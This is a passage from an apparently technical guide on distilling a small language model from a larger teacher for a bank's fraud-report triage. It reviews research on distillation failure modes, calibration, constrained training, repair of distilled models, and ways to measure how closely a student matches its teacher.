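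Ma tried three ways of using the available signals in training. The first kept all answers, the second ignored the wrong ones, and the third added a term that made right answers to a problem more likely than wrong ones.

| Training method (mean of two runs) | Problems solved | Tokens agreed on inside wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all answers | 76.2% | 28.3% |
| Learn only from right answers | 75.2% | 27.5% |
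| Favour right answers over wrong ones | 77.0% | 33.4% |

Two runs per method are too few to rank the methods, but none clearly reduced the problem. Ma attributes this to each method using only the disagreement at a token and the outcome of the whole answer. Each method therefore treats two tokens with the same disagreement in the same failed answer the same way, even if one comes before the error and the other after it.

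A method that treats them differently needs information about where each occurs in the answer. Ma lists three sources of this information but did not test them. People or a checking model can label each step as right or wrong. The teacher can continue the student's answer from several points to find where it can still reach a correct result. Or the training program can compare a right and a wrong answer to the same prompt and find where they diverge.

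All of this evidence comes from mathematics, so the percentages needn't hold for customer messages, but the mechanism could still matter for the bank. If the student's first sentence treats a theft as a disputed subscription, the rest of the reply may be sensible advice about subscriptions, and the teacher will assign it a high probability. Staff who review such replies should mark the sentence where the reply went wrong as well as grade the whole reply.

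### Agreement on repeated text

A student can also agree closely with its teacher and still produce useless output. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, trained a student whose answers grew longer and more repetitive while its overlap with the teacher stayed high. This happened because the two models used different special tokens to mark the end of an answer.

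The student and the teacher ended their answers with different tokens. The teacher gave the student's end token a tiny probability, so training suppressed it. The student didn't learn to use the teacher's end token instead, because it almost never wrote that token and this form of on-policy distillation scores only the tokens that the student writes. As a result, the student kept writing until it reached the length limit.

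The mathematics explains why the teacher's token never caught up. Let $p$ be the student's probability for the token it has just written, $A$ the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, and $\eta$ a small learning rate. In a simplified model with separate parameters for each position, one update changes $p$ by an amount $\Delta p$ that satisfies, to a close approximation,

$$|A|\,p\,(1-p)^2 \;\le\; \frac{|\Delta p|}{\eta} \;\le\; 2\,|A|\,p\,(1-p)^2.$$

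The change is nearly proportional to $p$ when $p$ is small. The factor $p(1-p)^2$ is about 0.15 at $p = 0.3$ and about one millionth when $p$ is one in a million. The student would also write a token with that one-in-a-million probability only about once in a million tries.

Two controls confirmed the cause. One treated the two end tokens as the same, and the other ignored the training signal wherever the student wrote an end token.

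| | Answers that hit the length limit in training | Mean answer length in validation (tokens) | Overlap with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different end tokens | 95% | 7,234 | 0.988 |
| End tokens treated as the same | 25% | 3,939 | 0.989 |
| End tokens ignored in training | 25% | 3,761 | About 0.99 |

The overlap in the last column is the probability the teacher gives to tokens in both models' top 16. It is nearly the same for the broken student and the working ones. Once a text has begun to repeat itself, more repetition is a good prediction of the next token, and the teacher predicts it too. Zhang, Liao and colleagues had the teacher continue the student's text from different points. The teacher rarely repeated itself when it started from the original prompt, but did so more often when it started after the student had begun repeating. An overlap score, like other measures of fidelity,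 depends on the text used to compute it.

Most mismatches do less damage. When the researchers artificially lowered the teacher's score for an ordinary word such as "The" or "So", the student stopped using the word and its accuracy fell only slightly. The harm arises when the answer requires the token, such as an end marker or a required piece of formatting. So the bank should compare the end and format tokens of both models before training, which takes minutes.

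A more general remedy is to switch to forward KL at positions where the student gives too little probability to the teacher's preferred tokens, as Zhang, Liao and colleagues did. Reverse KL gives little help with a token that the student hardly ever writes, whereas forward KL raises the token's probability in proportion to the teacher's. In their tests, average accuracy on mathematics was 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary on-policy distillation, and training steps took 2.5% to 6.8% longer. Training the student on suitable written answers first also brings its habits closer to the teacher's, but someone must obtain those answers, and Zhang, Liao and colleagues used 400,000 in their first stage.

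In *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*, Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut an answer short when the student and teacher agree for too long. Their training program averages the reverse KL over a sliding stretch of text and compares it with a threshold based on recent answers. If the average stays low for long enough, the program stops the answer and discards the text from the start of that stretch onward. Across four mathematics benchmarks and two students, average accuracy rose from 30.27% to 31.08%, and answers in training shrank from 1,480 tokens to 596.

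The saving in tokens is the more impressive result. The rule doesn't check whether an answer is right, and Ma's figures suggest that right answers contain as much agreement as wrong ones, so the rule probably cuts short some right answers too. This could hurt the bank if a required behaviour, such as telling the customer when the fraud team will respond, comes late in a reply.

### A student can get closer to the teacher and further from the truth

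A teacher is itself only an approximation of what people want. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, asked whether a student can improve its imitation by copying the teacher's imperfections, and gave this the name teacher hacking. In ordinary use nobody can measure it, because nobody has the true distribution of good answers. The researchers therefore built a setting in which they did:

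1. A model with 3 billion parameters, the oracle, supplied the truth by definition.
2. A teacher with 800 million parameters and a student with 250 million both learned from a limited set of the oracle's answers. For news summaries, the set covered 25,000 prompts.
3. The student then learned from the teacher's probabilities on 200,000 further prompts.
4. On prompts kept out of training, the researchers measured the student's distance from the teacher and its distance from the oracle, using KL divergence.

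When the student made 50 passes through a fixed set of teacher answers, its distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. Unlike in ordinary overfitting, the student kept getting better at matching the teacher on new prompts, which is the only standard that a normal project can measure.

When the teacher or the student wrote fresh answers for each pass, the rise disappeared. Stopping after one to three passes through the fixed set also did no visible harm. When the researchers used a fifth of the prompts with five answers to each, keeping the total number of answers constant, the student matched the teacher about as well as before but ended up further from the oracle. Adding second and third answers to the full set of prompts brought the student closer to both.

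If the bank has the budget for 10,000 teacher answers, it should therefore collect one answer to each of 10,000 different messages rather than five answers to each of 2,000. If it has run out of messages, collecting more answers to the same ones still helps.

Fresh data prevent the extra harm from long training on a fixed set, but they don't correct the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher misses a certain kind of fraud report, a student that learns from its new answers every day will still learn to miss it too. The size of the effect in a modern product is uncertain, because the experiment used small models and measured distance from an oracle rather than behaviour that customers notice.

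The researchers suggest a warning sign that needs no oracle. When they plotted the student's distance from the teacher against training time on logarithmic scales, fresh data gave a straight line. With fixed data, the distance left that line at about the time the harm began. The bank can check more directly by having its staff answer a few hundred messages and comparing the student's answers with theirs after every pass. These messages must be separate from the fraud reports it is saving for the final check.

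### A teacher with information that the student lacks

Some methods improve the teacher by giving it extra material, such as a worked solution or feedback on earlier attempts. Often the same model is both the teacher, with this material, and the student, with only the prompt. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Certainty* that the student then learns to sound as sure as a model that has seen the solution.

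Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the extra material, and $R$ equal 1 when the answer is right. The student should state a confidence equal to its real chance of success, $\mu(X) = \Pr(R=1\mid X)$. The teacher's confidence instead reflects $\mu_T(X,Z) = \Pr(R=1\mid X,Z)$.

Suppose the bank's student classifies 100 similar messages and gets 60 right. The teacher also sees an investigator's notes, which settle each case. With the notes, the right confidence in the student's answer is 1 for the 60 correct cases and 0 for the other 40. Without them, the student can't tell the two groups apart, so its best single figure is the average, 0.6, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.24. Zhang, Peng and colleagues prove in general that the best prediction of $\mu_T$ from $X$ alone is $\mu(X)$, and that the remaining error is the average variance of $\mu_T$ given $X$.

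So far nothing makes the student overconfident, because the teacher's high and low figures average out to the right level. The bias enters when developers choose material that helps the teacher succeed, as they usually do. The teacher then states a confidence near 1 in all 100 cases, and the student learns to do the same while still getting only 60 right. A further proposition concerns the spread of the teacher's answers. If $A$ is the answer, $H$ its entropy and $I$ the information that the extra material gives about it, then

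$$H(A\mid X,Z) = H(A\mid X) - I(A;Z\mid X).$$

The extra material makes the teacher's answers less varied, and reverse KL pushes the student towards the same narrow range even though the student lacks the evidence that justifies it.

The remedy leaves the teacher's influence on the answers alone and replaces only the stated confidence:

1. The student answers each training prompt several times without the extra material. Eight times was enough in the experiments.
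2. A checker marks the answers. If five of the eight are right, the target is 0.625.
3. The training program writes 0.625 over the confidence in the student's answer and over the one in the teacher's extra material.
4. Distillation continues as before.

The table gives the results for one model, Qwen3-8B, with expert demonstrations as the extra material.

| | Science: accuracy | Science: mean confidence | Tool use: accuracy | Tool use: mean confidence |
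|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 31.0% | 89.7% | 64.7% | 97.1% |
| Ordinary distillation | 49.1% | 97.2% | 67.6% | 99.6% |
| With measured success rates | 50.0% | 38.2% | 70.6% | 69.9% |

Zhang, Peng and colleagues compared models before and after ordinary distillation in eight cases, covering two models, two subjects and two methods. Mean confidence rose in all eight, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them narrowed. This contradicts their written claim that distillation widened the gap. The models were badly overconfident before distillation, and much of that overconfidence remained afterward.

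The clearer loss was in how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On the tool-use tasks in the table, a right answer had a strictly higher stated confidence than a wrong one in 39.6% of pairs before distillation and 8.5% afterwards, because the distilled model stated almost complete certainty for nearly every answer. With measured success rates, the figure was 55.5%. But distillation from demonstrations improved this measure in two of the four cases.

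Across the eight comparisons, the remedy lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points and raised it by as much as 4.7. Two reinforcement learning methods that penalise bad calibration through the reward achieved similar calibration on the science questions, but their accuracies were 65.8% and 61.6%, compared with 80.3% for the best version of the remedy.

Mean confidence can mislead in the same way as mean accuracy. On tool use, the repaired model's mean confidence of 69.9% almost equals its accuracy of 70.6%, but only because overconfidence on some answers cancelled underconfidence on others. When answers were grouped by stated confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy within the groups was still 22.8 percentage points. On science, the model had become underconfident by 11.8 points overall.

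Eight answers per message give success rates in steps of 12.5 percentage points, which is far too coarse for the bank's cut-off near 1%. The bank would need many more answers per message, or it could pool messages of the same kind, and it also needs a way to check the answers. The theory covers extra material rather than extra size, but a large teacher's stated confidence also describes its own success rate, not the student's, so the bank should be wary of training a small student to repeat it.

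### Choices and their costs

The bank can combine most of these measures, but it should begin with the checks that need no training.

| Choice | What it helps to prevent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the teacher returns the tokens that start required actions | Unneeded or missing actions | A few hundred prompts of each kind |
| Restore a known token at every position | Unneeded actions | Fewer needed actions (12.4 points in the tool-call study) |
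| Ask the teacher about the student's top tokens too | Unneeded actions that nobody predicted | Steps 16% longer; needed calls down 4.4 points |
| Adjust the token's score after training | Too many unneeded actions | Control over text generation, and separate cases for tuning |
| Match end and format tokens | Endless or malformed answers | A short check before training |
| Use forward KL where the student rarely writes the teacher's preferred tokens | Failure to pick up those tokens | Steps 2.5% to 6.8% longer |
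| Stop answers after long agreement | Wasted training on repetitive text | Sound answers may lose their endings |
| Label steps, or let the teacher continue from partial answers | Learning from failed attempts without correction | Expert time or more teacher output; untested in Ma's study |
| Generate fresh answers for each pass | Copying the teacher's imperfections | A model must write text throughout training |
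| Collect more varied prompts | The same, when the answers are fixed | Finding and clearing more real messages |
| Train confidence on measured success rates | Unwarranted certainty | About eight answers per prompt and a way to check them |

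## Build requirements into training, or repair the student afterwards

None of these choices reflects the bank's limits, which allow the student to miss at most 8% of fraud reports and forward at most 10% of ordinary traffic. The bank can build such requirements into training, as weights in the loss or as constraints, or repair the student after training.

### Weights in the loss

When some errors are more serious than others, engineers often weight the training loss to reflect this. With a ratio of 100 to 1, they would multiply the loss on every fraud report by 100. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with training on an ordinary loss and applying the weights to the predictions afterwards. The second method did better, even on the weighted loss.

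Their explanation is that a classifier has to learn how likely each answer is and then choose an output. Weights correct the choice, but they can weaken the incentive to learn. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, a message has probability $q$ of reporting fraud. If fraud has weight $w$ and everything else has weight 1, the output with the lowest expected weighted cross-entropy is

$$p^{w} = \frac{wq}{wq + (1-q)}.$$

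With $w = 99$, the ratio in the study, a true probability of 1% becomes an output of 50%, 10% becomes 92%, and 50% becomes 99%. Because the output is close to 1 over most of the range, learning more about a message barely changes the output.

For example, suppose a model gives every message a 50% chance of fraud, although the true figure is 30% for half of them and 70% for the rest. Learning to tell the two kinds apart lowers the ordinary cross-entropy by 0.082. With weights of 99 to 1, scaled to average 1, it lowers the loss by only 0.003, so the incentive to learn the difference is about a twenty-fifth as large. Near 1%, the probability at which a 99-to-1 decision changes, the incentives are about equal. Telling messages with a 0.5% chance of fraud from those with a 1.5% chance lowers the loss by 0.0013 without weights and 0.0014 with them. Autor and colleagues accept that weights might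 therefore help when the coarse distinctions are very easy to learn.

They tested both methods on chest X-rays and everyday photographs, with five training runs for each.

| Class with 99 times the weight | Mean weighted loss, weights in training | Mean weighted loss, weights applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 |
| Infiltration (another X-ray finding) | 0.214 | 0.211 |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 |
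| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 |

The final classifications improved less than the probabilities. The classification score rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia but stayed at 0.597 for infiltration. The experiments also did not involve text or distillation, so they give the bank reason to compare the two methods but do not prove that weights will harm its student.

Applying the weights afterwards gives the same decisions as the cut-off of 1/101 from the metric audit. It also lets the bank change the ratio without retraining, which is useful while customers and the fraud team disagree. However, the bank needs access to the student's probabilities, which must be reliable near 1%. If the bank can't adjust the outputs, it may do better to keep the weights in training, because Autor and colleagues found that weighted training clearly beat unweighted training with no adjustment.

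If the bank puts the weight on the hard-label term of the distillation loss, that term raises the student's fraud probabilities, but the soft-target term pulls them back towards the teacher's.

### A constraint with a held-out test

A weight sets an exchange rate between errors, but it can't guarantee that the student misses at most 8% of reports. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed algorithms that let the user set such a limit directly. They call them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A Seldonian algorithm $a$, given data $D$, must satisfy

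$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $g$ measures undesirable behaviour and is positive when there is too much of it, and $\delta$ is the probability of a bad result that the user will tolerate. The usual design works like this:

1. The user defines $g$ and $\delta$. The bank might set $g$ to the student's true miss rate minus 0.08, and $\delta$ to 0.05.
2. The algorithm splits the data into two parts.
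3. It uses one part to select a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the coming test.
4. It uses the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on $g$ for that candidate.
5. If the bound is at or below zero, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

With 50 fraud reports in the test, the bank's student passes only if it catches them all, because a single miss puts the upper bound on its miss rate at 9.1%, which is over the limit. A student with a true miss rate of 5%, well within the limit, would pass only about 8% of the time. With 500 reports, it could miss 29 and still pass, and would do so about 82% of the time. "No solution found" can mean that the student is bad or that the test is too small. The bank can keep the teacher while it collects more reports. It shouldn't keep testing new candidates on the same reports until one passes, because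 each attempt is another chance to pass by luck.

In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues used data on 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grades. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 of each other, with a probability of about 95%.

In another experiment, algorithms adjusted insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients. A standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data.

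Thomas and colleagues present these as proofs of principle. They also note that the framework can't prevent undesirable behaviour that the user never considered, so the bank still has to find out what its customers need.

### Training to a rate

The held-out test can reject a bad student, but the bank still has to train a good one. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, showed how to train a classifier under limits on its rates. Let $F$ be the fraud reports in the training data and $N$ the other messages, and let $p^+$ and $p^-$ be the shares of a set that the student forwards and does not forward. The bank's two limits become

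$$p^-(F) \le 0.08 \qquad\text{and}\qquad p^+(N) \le 0.10.$$

The training program then minimises its usual loss while keeping within both limits. Cotter and colleagues prefer limits to penalties because a limit means the same thing however many other limits there are, whereas the right size for a penalty depends on the other penalties.

They also constrain churn, the share of decisions that change when a new model replaces an old one. If the old model is the teacher, churn is the share of decisions on which teacher and student disagree. On the bank's 50 fraud reports, churn equals the off-metric loss from the first section. It is 24% if the student missed the same three reports as the teacher and twelve others, or 36% if it caught those three and missed fifteen others.

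A limit on churn therefore discourages the student from correcting the teacher's mistakes. Loss-only churn avoids this by counting only the changes that turn a right decision into a wrong one. It is 26% in the first case and 32% in the second, as a share of the 47 reports that the teacher handled correctly. Ordinary churn needs no labels, though, so the bank could measure it on any messages it has.

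Training a student to meet a required rate is hard because a rate is calculated from a count, and small changes to the student usually leave the count unchanged. Suppose the student forwards a message when its score is above zero. Raising the score of a missed report from −0.5 to −0.4 is progress, but the number of misses stays the same. The gradient of the rate is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the training program can't use it to work out how to change the student.

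The usual remedy is a continuous substitute such as the hinge, $\max(0, 1-f)$, where $f$ is the score. If nine of ten fraud reports score 0.5 and the other scores −0.5, the student misses one in ten, but the average hinge is $(9 \times 0.5 + 1.5)/10 = 0.6$. To bring that average down to 0.08, training would have to keep raising the scores of reports that the student already forwards, which might make it forward many more ordinary messages too.

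Cotter and colleagues use the smooth substitute, the hinge, only to compute the gradient that updates the student. They set the constraint's weight from the real count of missed reports. While the student misses more than 8% of the reports, the weight increases, which pushes the student to forward more of them. Once the student meets the limit, the weight can decrease, whatever the value of the hinge.

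Cotter and colleagues' guarantee covers a random mixture of models, with at most one more model than there are constraints. With two constraints, the bank might have to store three students and choose one at random for each message, so two identical messages could be treated differently. They also describe ways to produce a single model, but without the guarantee.

They also suggest requiring high accuracy on a small set of "egregious examples", cases the model should never get wrong. This suits the bank's rule that the student must not miss any plain fraud report. However, they warn that constraints on small datasets carry a greater risk of overfitting. A student can meet every limit in training and still break some on new messages, so the bank still needs the held-out test.

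### Constraints on language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian design to language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. One learned model scores how helpful an answer is, and another scores how harmful it is. Training maximises helpfulness under a deliberately strict limit on average harm, and the trained model is then tested on held-out data.

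With $\delta = 0.1$, the smallest model had no failures in 30 trials, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%. Every candidate also passed its safety test, so these trials don't show how well the test rejects bad models.

The guarantee covers the average harm score, and it assumes that users' prompts resemble those in the data. It also depends on how accurately the harm model scores answers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the harm model in an earlier system for reacting to trigger words rather than to the meaning of an answer. The bank's check is easier, because it can look for a case in the fraud team's queue without using a learned model.

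A limit on an average can hide serious failures, just as an average score can, because a model can meet it by doing very well on easy examples and badly on hard ones. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, instead set a limit for each training example. An average limit has one adjustable weight for all examples, but here each example has its own weight, which increases while the example still breaks its limit.

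They compared the methods on the worst 5% of test cases, using the mean of the quantity they had constrained (lower is better):

| Method | Choosing when to call a tool | Refusing unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 16 | 0.32 |
| Limit on the average | 18 | 0.31 |
| Limit on each example | 9.4 | 0.09 |

In a third task, ranking search results, neither a stricter average limit nor a larger penalty removed the worst violations. In the safety test, the model with individual limits refused every unsafe prompt, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. The alternatives reached the same refusal rate, but their win rates fell by 9%.

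A limit on an individual example can be too strict when the example has the wrong label or no good answer. Hounie and colleagues let training loosen a limit in exchange for a penalty that the user controls. For the bank, this would stop a few disputed subscriptions from distorting how the student treats everything else.

Hounie and colleagues' method could be adapted to distillation fairly directly, because it already minimises the KL divergence from a reference model. The bank could use its teacher as the reference and require a high probability of a tool call on every fraud report and a low one on every other message. But they studied fine-tuning rather than compression, so the bank would have to test whether a much smaller student can meet these requirements.

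Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Large Language Model Distillation*, describe work on constraints in distillation itself as scarce. They trained students on mathematics problems to give as many right answers as possible while keeping their KL divergence from the teacher below 0.35. An answer earns its reward only if it stays within this limit. Otherwise it receives a penalty that grows with the divergence.

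Students trained only for right answers had the highest accuracy, between 75% and 80%, but another model rated their reasoning as better in only 12% to 19% of comparisons. The constrained students did better on this measure, and their accuracy was still competitive.

This constraint keeps the student close to the teacher, which does not guarantee the behaviour that customers need. The student in the first section that underrated a possible fraud report had a reverse KL of only 0.120, well within a budget of 0.35. The bank could use Zimmer and colleagues' method to preserve the teacher's general behaviour, but it would need separate limits for fraud reports.

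### Repair after distillation

A bank that buys a finished student may have no access to its training data or its teacher. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, propose a repair for this situation. It needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For a question about where fortune cookies originated, the preferred answer is San Francisco and the rejected one is China. It also needs proxy data, other text that stands in for the missing training data.

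The preference loss for each pair is

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\ln P(\text{preferred}) - \alpha \ln \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{\text{odds}(\text{preferred})}{\text{odds}(\text{rejected})}\right).$$

$P$ is the student's probability for an answer, adjusted for length, and the odds are $P/(1-P)$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.1 in the experiments. The first term makes the preferred answer more likely. The second term raises its odds relative to those of the rejected answer, which might otherwise become more likely too.

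Minimising this loss without restriction could damage the student's other abilities. The method therefore estimates, from 10,000 proxy examples, how much each possible change to the student's parameters $\theta$ would alter its outputs. It then takes one step:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \beta\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{pref}}(\theta).$$

The matrix $G$ holds the estimated sensitivities, $\beta$ sets the step size, and $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the step in directions that would change the proxy outputs a lot and allows a larger step in directions that would hardly affect them.

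Shubham and colleagues tested the repair on students distilled from two teachers. The students of a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters had 120 to 760 million, and those of a Qwen model with 1.8 billion had 200 million to 1.2 billion. They used one benchmark for ethics and one for truthfulness. To check for damage, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Students | Improvement in ethics score | Improvement in truthfulness score | Largest rise in perplexity |
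|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.32% to 8.55% | 1.58% to 4.77% | 1.56% |
| Qwen | 5.26% to 8.48% | 3.95% to 6.10% | 0.35% |

The scores are log-odds, which makes percentage changes hard to interpret. In the largest GPT-2 student, the best repair moved the ethics score from −3.51 to −3.81 and the truthfulness score from 6.29 to 5.99. Both fell by 0.30, but the percentage change is 8.55% for ethics and 4.77% for truthfulness because the starting values differ.

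Lower scores are better, so they presumably compare the odds of rejected answers with those of preferred ones. If so, the repair cut the odds in favour of false answers from about 540 to 1 to about 400 to 1. That shift is real but would rarely change which answer the student ranks higher.

Shubham and colleagues report no scores for the teachers, so their results don't show how much truthfulness the students lost in distillation or how much of it the repair restored. They also don't compare the repair with ordinary preference training on the same pairs. They acknowledge that they tested only small models on two benchmarks and did not study open-ended answers.

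Perplexity is also an average, so a small rise could hide a large loss on a few kinds of message. If the proxy data contain no fraud reports, the method does not specifically protect the student's handling of them. The bank should therefore add messages that the student already handles well to the proxy data, and leave out those where it wants the student's behaviour to change. It should also rerun all its tests afterwards, since preference training can fail to remove traits that the student inherited from its teacher.

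### Choosing a method

If the bank has access to the student's probabilities, it should try adjusting the cut-off first, because that needs no training. But if the student breaks both limits, like the one in the tool-call example, changing the cut-off would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. If no cut-off meets both limits, the student has to get better at telling the messages apart, and heavier weights in the loss may well make that harder.

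Constrained training suits a firm limit if the bank controls the training and has enough labelled cases to train on and to hold back. It may still find no solution, in which case the bank can try a larger student or keep sending the difficult messages to the teacher. Weights in the loss better suit a rough preference between errors, especially in a product that returns only a label and gives the bank nothing to adjust.

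Repair is mainly an option when distilling again would be slow or impossible, either because another company trained the student or because a fault appears after launch. So far, the evidence supports using repair to make small changes to a student's preferences. A student that misses 15 of 50 fraud reports needs a much larger change, and the bank should keep it out of service until a new version passes the test.

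## Measure how closely the student matches the teacher

A new version of the student may meet both of the bank's limits and still treat many customers differently from the teacher. To find out how many, the bank can run both models on the same messages and compare their outputs. It doesn't need the right answers for this, so it can use as many real messages as it likes.

### Top-1 agreement and predictive KL

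Stanton and colleagues measure fidelity in two ways. Let $p_{ik}$ be the teacher's probability for answer $k$ in case $i$, let $q_{ik}$ be the student's, and let there be $n$ cases. Top-1 agreement is the share of cases in which both models rank the same answer first:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_k p_{ik} = \arg\max_k q_{ik}\big]$$

The term in brackets counts as 1 when the first choices match and 0 when they differ. Average predictive KL is the mean, over all cases, of the KL divergence from the teacher to the student:

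$$K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_k p_{ik}\ln\frac{p_{ik}}{q_{ik}}$$

Agreement is easy to interpret, since 97% means that the student's first choice differs from the teacher's on 30 messages in 1,000. But it doesn't measure differences below the first choice, so the student in the first section that underrated a possible fraud report would count as agreeing with its teacher.

KL does reflect that difference, but its average is hard to interpret. Suppose there are two labels and the average KL is about 0.07. The teacher could be giving its first choice 90% on every message while the student gives it 75%, which changes no first choices. The same average could come from twelve fraud reports among 1,000 messages, if the teacher gives fraud a 90% chance in each, the student gives it 0.1%, and the two match exactly on the other messages.

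The two measures can also rank students differently. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) compares a student trained on written answers with one trained by on-policy distillation. The student trained on written answers had the same top choice as the teacher on 94.25% of tokens, against 93.82% for the on-policy student. But the on-policy student was closer to the teacher by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, where it had the lower value (0.0147 against 0.0172).

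The total variation distance, $\tfrac12\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$, relates more directly to decisions. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured it on 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 language models. The share of tokens whose first choice changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, so an average of 0.04 meant that about 4% of first choices changed. Felicio also compared results reported on different models and texts. When two compressors clearly differed in how many choices they changed, ranking them by KL gave the wrong order in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for total variation.

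The rule is less reliable elsewhere. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) tested it on compressed versions of a 421-million-parameter classifier and found a typical ratio of 1.75 on unfamiliar questions. If the bank can run both models, it should count the changed decisions directly.

### The range of agreement in the bank example

The bank's teacher and student are both 94.0% accurate, but accuracy alone doesn't determine how often they agree. They agree whenever both are right and differ whenever only one is. Agreement is therefore lowest when they never get the same message wrong, and highest when they get the same messages wrong and give the same wrong answers.

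The teacher made 57 routine errors and missed 3 fraud reports, while the student made 45 routine errors and missed 15 fraud reports, so each made 60 errors. If none of these errors coincide, the models differ on 120 of the 1,000 messages and agree on 88.0%, which is the lower bound on their agreement.

If all 45 of the student's errors on routine messages are among the teacher's 57, the models differ on 12 routine messages. If all 3 reports the teacher missed are among the 15 the student missed, they also differ on 12 reports. The upper bound on agreement is therefore 97.6%, with the models differing on 24 messages.

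| Invented example | Errors overlap as much as possible | Errors never overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 928 | 880 |
| Only the teacher right | 12 | 60 |
| Only the student right | 12 | 60 |
| Both models wrong | 48 | 0 |
| **Agreement, all messages** | **97.6%** | **88.0%** |
| Fraud reports that only the teacher passed on | 12 | 15 |
| Agreement on the 50 fraud reports | 76% | 64% |

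Even with 97.6% agreement, the student loses twelve fraud reports that the teacher would have passed on. The bank should therefore calculate agreement separately for fraud reports. It could also report the share of cases that both models get right, which *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) calls correctness agreement. This measure does not count shared mistakes as agreement.

### A control for the agreement that accuracy forces

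Accurate models agree on many cases even when neither learned from the other. Suppose three models are trained independently and are 95%, 75% and 55% accurate. The first is wrong on 5% of cases and the second on 25%, so both are right, and therefore agree, on at least 70%. The third can agree with the first on at most 60%. Stanton and colleagues use these figures to warn against calling the 75% model a better distillation of the 95% model than the 55% model is, since neither learned from it.

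Their remedy is a control:

1. Train a second teacher independently of the first.
2. Distil a second student from it, using the same procedure as for the real student.
3. Measure how often each student agrees with the first teacher.

If the real student agrees with its teacher on 90% of cases and the control student agrees with the same teacher on 89%, only one percentage point of the agreement is specific to this teacher. Stanton and colleagues found that control students often matched the teacher nearly as closely as the real students did.

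If a second teacher is too expensive, the bank could at least train a student of the same size on human labels. Khan and Tiwari made a similar comparison after removing 12 of their classifier's 28 layers, which changed 44.0% of its decisions on familiar kinds of question. Distillation from the full model cut this to 8.6%, and training the shortened model on labels alone cut it to 9.7%. Nearly all the recovered agreement therefore came from learning the task, although language models had written the labels.

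### Why students fail to match their teachers

Stanton and colleagues (2021) were the first to separate these issues systematically. They began with a case in which distillation works as people expect. The teacher, a small network, learned to read handwritten digits from only 200 images and was about 85% accurate. They then trained a student with the same design on the teacher's outputs for the standard 60,000 digit images and up to 700,000 other images of handwritten characters. With enough of these extra images, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images and copied its mistakes.

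The result was very different for ResNet-56, a deeper network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Even with an identical design and thousands of extra synthetic images, the student agreed with its teacher on less than 80% of test images. Stanton and colleagues looked for the cause:

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The student is too small | Double the student's depth | Agreement rose by only 2 to 3 points |
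| The type of network is unsuitable | Use a different type, VGG | Agreement stayed at 85% or below |
| The student sees too few kinds of image | Add rotated, blended or synthetic images | 86% at best, against 84.5% with simple crops and flips |
| The student reuses the teacher's training images | Distil on images the teacher never saw | Agreement rose slightly, to about 85% at best |
| Training doesn't find a matching student | Check agreement on the student's own training images | 79% after 300 passes, 83% after 5,000 |

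The last row, from a smaller network, points to training as the main cause, because it can fail to find a perfect match even when one exists. A student of identical design could match the teacher perfectly by having the same parameters. When Stanton and colleagues started such a student 37.5% of the way from random parameters to the teacher's, it reached nearly 100% agreement, but when they started it 25% of the way or less, training settled on a different and worse solution. More varied data give the student more of the teacher's behaviour to learn from but also make the training problem harder to solve.

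Matching the teacher less closely sometimes made the student more accurate. When the student was trained on few images, it was more accurate than a teacher with the same architecture. Adding synthetic images brought it closer to the teacher and made it less accurate. When the teacher combined three networks, and so was considerably more accurate than a single network, the student became both more accurate and closer to the teacher as the data grew. Whether copying helps therefore depends partly on how much better the teacher is than a student trained without one.

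Even then, a closer match to the teacher did not always mean higher accuracy. A student distilled on the teacher's own training images was more accurate than one distilled on fresh images, but matched the teacher less closely. But among students of such combined teachers, the one that matched its teacher most closely was always the best calibrated.

### Gains that need no teacher

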